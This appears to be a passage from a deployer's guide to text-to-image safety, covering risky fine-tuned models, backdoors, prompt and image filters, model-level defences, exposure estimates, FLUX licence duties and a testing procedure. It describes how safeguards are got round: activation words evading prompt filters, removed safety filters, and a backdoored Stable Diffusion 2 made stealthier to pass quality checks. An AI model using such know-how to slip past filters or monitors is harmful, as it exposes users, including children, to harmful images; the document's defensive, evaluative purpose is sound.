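| Base model family | Tailored models | Share of those that name a base |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrious, derived from SDXL | 7,917 | 35.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.x and 2.x | 4,812 | 21.7% |
| Pony, derived from SDXL | 4,779 | 21.6% |
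| FLUX.1 | 1,844 | 8.3% |
| SDXL itself | 1,341 | 6.1% |
| Z-Image | 830 | 3.7% |
| All others | 612 | 2.8% |

SDXL and its descendants account for nearly two thirds of the models counted in the table, although SDXL had the lowest average rate of harmful images among the five models in Giakoumoglou and colleagues' human evaluation. The counts mainly reflect which models hobbyists like to build on. They don't show that one base is easier to misuse than another, because the table doesn't count the harmless derivatives in each family.

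About 95% of the tailored models are adapters. A service that lets customers load their own adapters runs models that nobody at the company has tested. Wang and colleagues sampled 170 tailored models and had a judge model rate their images for harmfulness from 1 to 5. On prompts in each model's own harmful category, the average was 3.42, against 3.07 for the base models, and it rose to 3.49 when the prompt included the model's activation words. These differences were measured with only 34 prompts. They are modest, which may be partly because the base models already comply with many harmful requests.

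Activation words can also get around a prompt filter. Of the 202,617 that Wang and colleagues collected, 27% were only weakly related in meaning to either the model's description or its harmful use. Replacing the full model may also remove the image filter, since only 45 of the 1,141 full models included Stable Diffusion's safety filter, and eight of those came with instructions for disabling it.

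The problem remains when users buy access from a hosting company, because two commercial providers offered 3,930 of the tailored models through their programming interfaces. An archive site still gave access to 997 models that Civitai, the largest host, had removed, so bans on one site also have limited effect.

Someone may also have tampered with a model that looks ordinary. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, altered Stable Diffusion 2 so that harmless prompts such as "a photo of a cat" produced hateful memes. An innocent user can type such a backdoor trigger by accident, and it contains nothing unsafe for a prompt filter to block. An image filter may also miss the memes. Stable Diffusion's own safety filter classifies one of them as safe, and a classifier with over 90% accuracy on unsafe images in general correctly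 classified only 44% of hateful memes.

The simplest version of the attack was fairly easy to notice because prompts for dogs, trucks and aeroplanes also produced memes. For one meme, it raised the FID, a measure of distance from real images, from 40.4 to 91.9 on 2,000 ordinary captions. With a stealthier version, Wu and colleagues reduced that to 49.4, and for another meme the FID was within 0.03 of the clean model's. A routine image-quality check or a set of risky prompts could easily miss the tampering.

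A deployer who uses the developer's own release can compare the file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, with the one the developer publishes. A fine-tuned copy has no clean original to match, so the best available test is to generate many images from ordinary prompts on subjects the service's customers ask for, because an attacker who wants to reach those customers would choose such a subject.

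### What filters add

For *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang and colleagues tested four filters with Stable Diffusion 1.4, separately and together. Two examine the prompt: a list of forbidden words and a classifier that considers the whole text. The other two examine the image. One looks mainly for sexual content, and the other, called Q16, looks for a wider range of inappropriate pictures. The risk ratios were:

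| Filter | Average of 14 categories | Explicit sexual content | Terrifying images | Other disturbing images | Logos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 97.6% | 85.2% | 78.9% | 73.7% |
| Word list | 11.9% | 2.1% | 22.1% | 29.4% | 2.3% |
| Text classifier | 24.7% | 1.3% | 27.6% | 39.3% | 62.7% |
| Image filter for sexual content | 66.2% | 17.2% | 83.7% | 78.9% | 73.7% |
| Q16 | 51.0% | 83.4% | 25.0% | 36.9% | 72.0% |
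| All four | 8.9% | 0.0% | 18.2% | 26.2% | 2.3% |

Each filter has large gaps. The image filter for sexual content blocks almost no frightening pictures, and Q16 misses most sexual ones. Even when used together, the four filters let through about a quarter of the prompts for miscellaneous disturbing images.

The combined figure of 8.9% also depends on a word list that a deployer may not be able to match. Existing lists missed much of the benchmark's content, so Zhang and colleagues compiled a new one for its categories. Without that list, the other three filters would have let through at most about 24%. This upper limit assumes that, in each category, the best of the three filters catches everything the other two catch, so the true figure is probably between 9% and 24%.

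The published results contain some inconsistencies. They give the text classifier an average of 17.0%, but its 14 category figures average 24.7%. For weapons, the classifier alone has a lower risk ratio (11%) than the combination that includes it (18.1%), which shouldn't happen if the combination blocks everything that any of its parts blocks.

Because all the prompts in this test were risky, it gives no false-alarm rates. Jin, Weng and colleagues, in *JailbreakDiffBench*, supply them. They tested prompt filters on 10,000 harmless prompts from real users and 5,750 harmful ones, including 2,000 adversarial prompts. They tested image filters on 6,000 harmless and 5,439 harmful images. Selected results were:

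| Filter | What it examines | Harmful items caught | Harmless items blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public word list | Prompt | 15.6% | 1.6% |
| NSFW-Text-Classifier | Prompt | 83.5% | 14.6% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Prompt | 43.8% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, given examples | Prompt | 76.6% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o, without examples | Prompt | 90.8% | 54.8% |
| Q16 | Image | 41.0% | 6.4% |
| Azure's moderation service | Image | 21.4% | 0.1% |
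| GPT-4o | Image | 86.4% | 2.9% |

The public word list caught less than a sixth of the harmful prompts, so Zhang and colleagues may have gained a lot by writing their own. Their text classifier appears to be NSFW-Text-Classifier. If so, the classifier that gave them good results also wrongly flags about one in seven harmless prompts.

On a real service, most blocked requests may be innocent. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 daily requests are harmful. At these rates, the text classifier would block 835 of the harmful requests and

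0.146 × 99,000 ≈ 14,500

harmless ones, so about 95% of the people it refused would have done nothing wrong. OpenAI's service would block only about 140 harmless requests but miss more than half of the harmful ones. False alarms also add up when filters work together. If the text classifier and Q16 make their mistakes independently, together they block

1 − (1 − 0.146) × (1 − 0.064) ≈ 20%

of harmless requests.

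Speed also limits the choice. Q16 took about 0.14 seconds per image, while Llava Guard, a safety model that combines vision and language, took 12.6 seconds and caught only slightly more of the harmful images.

Adversarial prompts still get some harmful images past combined filters. Jin and colleagues tested seven models with the same two filters, and the best attack on each model succeeded on 6.8% to 8.3% of 400 prompts. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1 [dev] tied at 8.25%. With the filters, the choice of model made little difference to the attack success rate, though the same models might differ widely without them.

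### What changes to the model add

An operator can also make the model itself less likely to generate harmful images. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) steers each denoising step away from unsafe content without changing the model's weights. SafetyDPO, MACE and TRCE retrain the weights. SafetyDPO and MACE combine several components that specialise in different kinds of content, while TRCE changes how the model handles both the text and the image.

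Zhang and colleagues applied nine such defences to Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives the risk ratios for these four, with two measures of what each defence did to ordinary images:

| Defence | Sexual | Violent | Disturbing | Illegal activity | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 74.2% | 85.2% | 73.7% | – | 30.97 |
| SLD | 87.4% | 17.9% | 39.1% | 32.2% | 14.90 | 29.99 |
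| SafetyDPO | 46.0% | 18.1% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 15.82 | 30.00 |
| MACE | 19.0% | 1.1% | 9.6% | 15.3% | 36.52 | 25.08 |
| TRCE | 3.2% | 11.4% | 29.9% | 40.1% | 12.11 | 30.48 |

Lower FID and higher CLIP scores are better. Here FID apparently measures the distance from the original model's images, since the undefended model has no FID score.

MACE gives the broadest protection of the four, but it lowers the CLIP score by 5.9 points. In the hardened-encoder experiment, a single adversarially chosen wrong character lowered Stable Diffusion 1.5's score by about 4 points, though on a different set of captions. A defence that lowers the score more than an attack does is hard to justify for a service whose customers want accurate pictures.

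TRCE is the better choice for a service mainly worried about sexual content, because it nearly eliminates that content with little measured damage to ordinary images. It still lets through 40% of the prompts about illegal activity. SLD is the easiest to add because it needs no training, but it barely affects sexual content.

All four defenses had difficulty with copyrighted characters. MACE reduced the risk ratio for these characters from 82.6% to 28.1% and TRCE reduced it to 15.7%, but SLD only reduced it to 64.6%, and SafetyDPO's training collapsed. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the many ways a model can draw the same cartoon character and to how little the characters have in common. For political figures, MACE and TRCE both brought the risk ratio below 6%.

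These quality scores may understate how much the defences degrade a model's output. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that models with safety training can have competitive FID and CLIP scores while getting more objects, attributes, counts and relationships wrong. The paper uses a benchmark made up of specific questions about each picture. A furniture shop should run the same kind of test on its own prompts, because a model that draws a handsome table with five chairs instead of the requested six could still have a good FID.

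Results on Stable Diffusion 1.4 don't necessarily hold for newer models. On FLUX.1 [dev], a defence described in *AEGIS* (2026) cut the rate of nudity on the I2P prompts from 37.0% to 13.4%, so useful reductions are possible there too. In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, the researchers set the strength of their steering method to 3 for Z-Image and 5 for the other models. An operator who copies a setting from one model to another may get too little protection or unnecessarily poor pictures.

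### Estimating exposure

A rough estimate of exposure multiplies the number of risky requests in each category, n, by the risk ratio for that category, r, and adds up the results:

expected risky prompts that succeed = Σ n · r

With 1,000 risky requests a day spread evenly over the 14 categories, Stable Diffusion 1.4 would produce a risky image for about

1,000 × 0.790 = 790

of them without a filter and

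1,000 × 0.089 = 89

with the combined filter. If the special word list worked no better than having no list, the second figure could be as high as about 240.

The even spread is unrealistic, and the filtered estimate depends on the mix of requests. It would be zero if all the requests were for explicit sexual content and 262 if they were all for miscellaneous disturbing images. A deployer that has run a pilot can replace the even spread with the mix in its logs.

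The estimate also assumes two images per request, as in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*. A service that returns one image would have between 46 and 89 successes. The lower figure applies if every prompt is equally likely to succeed, and the higher figure if some prompts always succeed and the rest never do.

Another assumption is that the remaining requests are safe. Suppose the service also receives 99,000 ordinary requests, and one in a thousand produces an upsetting picture that the filter misses. Those 99 pictures outnumber the ones from all the deliberate requests, and a test that uses only risky prompts would miss them all.

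The assumption most likely to be wrong is that people ask once and give up. Suppose each of the 1,000 requests comes from a different person, who rewords it whenever it fails. If each attempt independently has an 8.9% chance of success, about 24% of people would succeed within three attempts, 37% within five and 61% within ten. With up to ten attempts each, the service would give a risky image to about 610 people a day instead of 89.

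The attempts are not independent. A prompt filter usually returns the same result for the same text, so repeating a blocked prompt usually doesn't help, and some requests may fail however the user words them. But people learn from each refusal, and one person can share a successful prompt with thousands of others. The average success rate on a benchmark then hardly matters, because everyone is using a prompt that works.

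Under the same assumptions, suspending an account after three failed attempts would reduce the number of people who succeed from 610 to about 240, even with the same filter. Automatic suspension would be unfair, though, because at a false-alarm rate of 14.6%, a customer who makes 20 harmless requests can expect about three refusals. Someone should therefore review the account before suspending it.

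### A private copy, a public service and a children's product

If someone runs a private copy to make harmful images, the unfiltered estimate of 790 applies, because they can turn the filter off. Even a retrained model gives limited protection, since the owner can replace it with the original weights. An owner with no such intention mainly risks getting an unexpected picture or downloading a tampered file. Checking where the file came from is more useful to this person than a word list.

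A public service controls the weights, the filters and the accounts, so it can use all the measures above. Its main difficulty is that blocking more harmful images usually means refusing more harmless prompts. One sensible approach is to flag suspicious prompts with a fast classifier and have a slower, more accurate model review only those, instead of refusing them all.

A children's product probably receives few deliberately harmful requests, so its risk comes mostly from accidents and from pictures that would not trouble an adult. The combined filter is weakest on the kinds of images that matter most for such a product. It stopped all the explicit sexual images, but let through terrifying images for 18% of the prompts and disturbing ones for 26%. Its average of 8.9% would therefore lead the company to underestimate its risk.

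A children's product can restrict prompts more than a general service can. If a child chooses one of 200 subjects and one of 10 styles, there are only 2,000 possible prompts. Staff can generate pictures for all of them in advance, discard the bad ones and serve the rest from storage, so nobody can enter an adversarial prompt. If the product has to accept free text, a strict filter makes more sense than it would in a general service, because refusing a harmless request for a dragon does much less harm than showing a child something frightening.

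### What FLUX's licences require

Users of FLUX.1 [dev] must accept a non-commercial licence and acknowledge a usage policy before downloading the weights, according to the page for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev]*. FLUX.2 [dev] also has a non-commercial licence, and the European Open Source AI Index (2026) notes that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has not approved the licence. A business therefore needs to check that it has the right to use a model before it considers safety.

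Companies that pay to run a FLUX [dev] model on their own machines agree to Black Forest Labs' *Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms*. They must follow applicable law and either maintain filters that prevent unlawful or infringing content or review images for such content before distributing them, even privately. The *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* contain the same choice between filters and review. A company that wants to offer the model to its own users through an API must first contact Black Forest Labs' sales department.

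The non-commercial licence also requires filters or manual review. According to the page for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, the company may contact known deployers at random to check that they have one or the other. A deployer should therefore keep records of which filter was running and when, or of who reviewed the images.

According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Kontext [dev]*, the company's hosted service always filters child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent, while developers can adjust the filters for other categories, such as gore. Anyone who moves from the hosted service to downloaded weights has to replace both kinds of filter.

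Meeting the licence terms doesn't make a product safe for its audience. The duty they impose covers unlawful or infringing images, and frightening images are usually not unlawful or infringing. It also sets no minimum detection rate, although the filters that Jin and colleagues tested caught between 0% and 91% of the harmful items.

Black Forest Labs (2026), which developed FLUX.2, reports that an outside company, Cinder, tried to provoke harmful output from each of the five open-weight FLUX.2 models before their release. Such tests can reveal problems in the original weights, but they don't establish the risk of a deployed service because they can't cover the adapters, filters and settings that a deployer adds later.

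### Testing before release and afterwards

A deployer can turn these points into a procedure:

1. Record the exact weights, text encoder, adapters, prompt enhancer, sampler settings and filters, and compare the checksums with the developer's. If the service accepts customers' adapters, decide who will test them.
2. Write down what counts as harmful for this audience, category by category, and how many failures a day would be acceptable. Do this before looking at any results.
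3. Generate images from ordinary prompts that resemble the service's expected traffic, using several seeds for each. Have people look for wrong, upsetting or strangely repetitive images, since repetition may be a sign of tampering.
4. Run plainly worded risky prompts and a published set of adversarial ones through the complete service. Record whether the prompt filter, the model or the image filter stopped each request, and repeat the test on the bare model to see what the filters contribute.
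5. Run harmless prompts through the filters to measure false alarms, including innocent ones that mention sensitive subjects, such as a history lesson about a war.
6. Have people check a sample of the images that the filters passed as well as those they blocked. Otherwise the test can't reveal what the filters miss.
7. Release the service to a small group first, with a limit on attempts and an easy way to report a picture. Use the logs to replace the guesses in the exposure estimate.

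The lower the failure rate a deployer will accept, the more prompts the test needs. If none of n independent prompts fails, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would probably have produced at least one failure. A claim that the rate is below one in a thousand therefore needs about 3,000 prompts without a failure. At that rate, a service with 100,000 requests a day could still produce up to 100 bad pictures daily, so a children's product would need a much larger test or pictures that staff have already reviewed.

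The company should repeat the test whenever anything on the list in the first step changes, including a filter that an outside provider updates. It should also re-test when researchers publish a new attack, when users report a new kind of failure, and at a fixed interval, such as every three months. Reusing the same prompts and seeds makes it easier to detect a small change. With 1,000 new prompts, a risk ratio of 8.9% has a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points, which could easily hide a small increase in risk.

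Each re-test also needs some new prompts that the people who tune the filters haven't seen. Otherwise they may fit the word list to the test, and the score will improve while the service remains just as exposed. If a re-test exceeds the limit set in the second step, the company can return to the last version that passed while it looks for the cause, provided it has kept the old weights, filters and settings.
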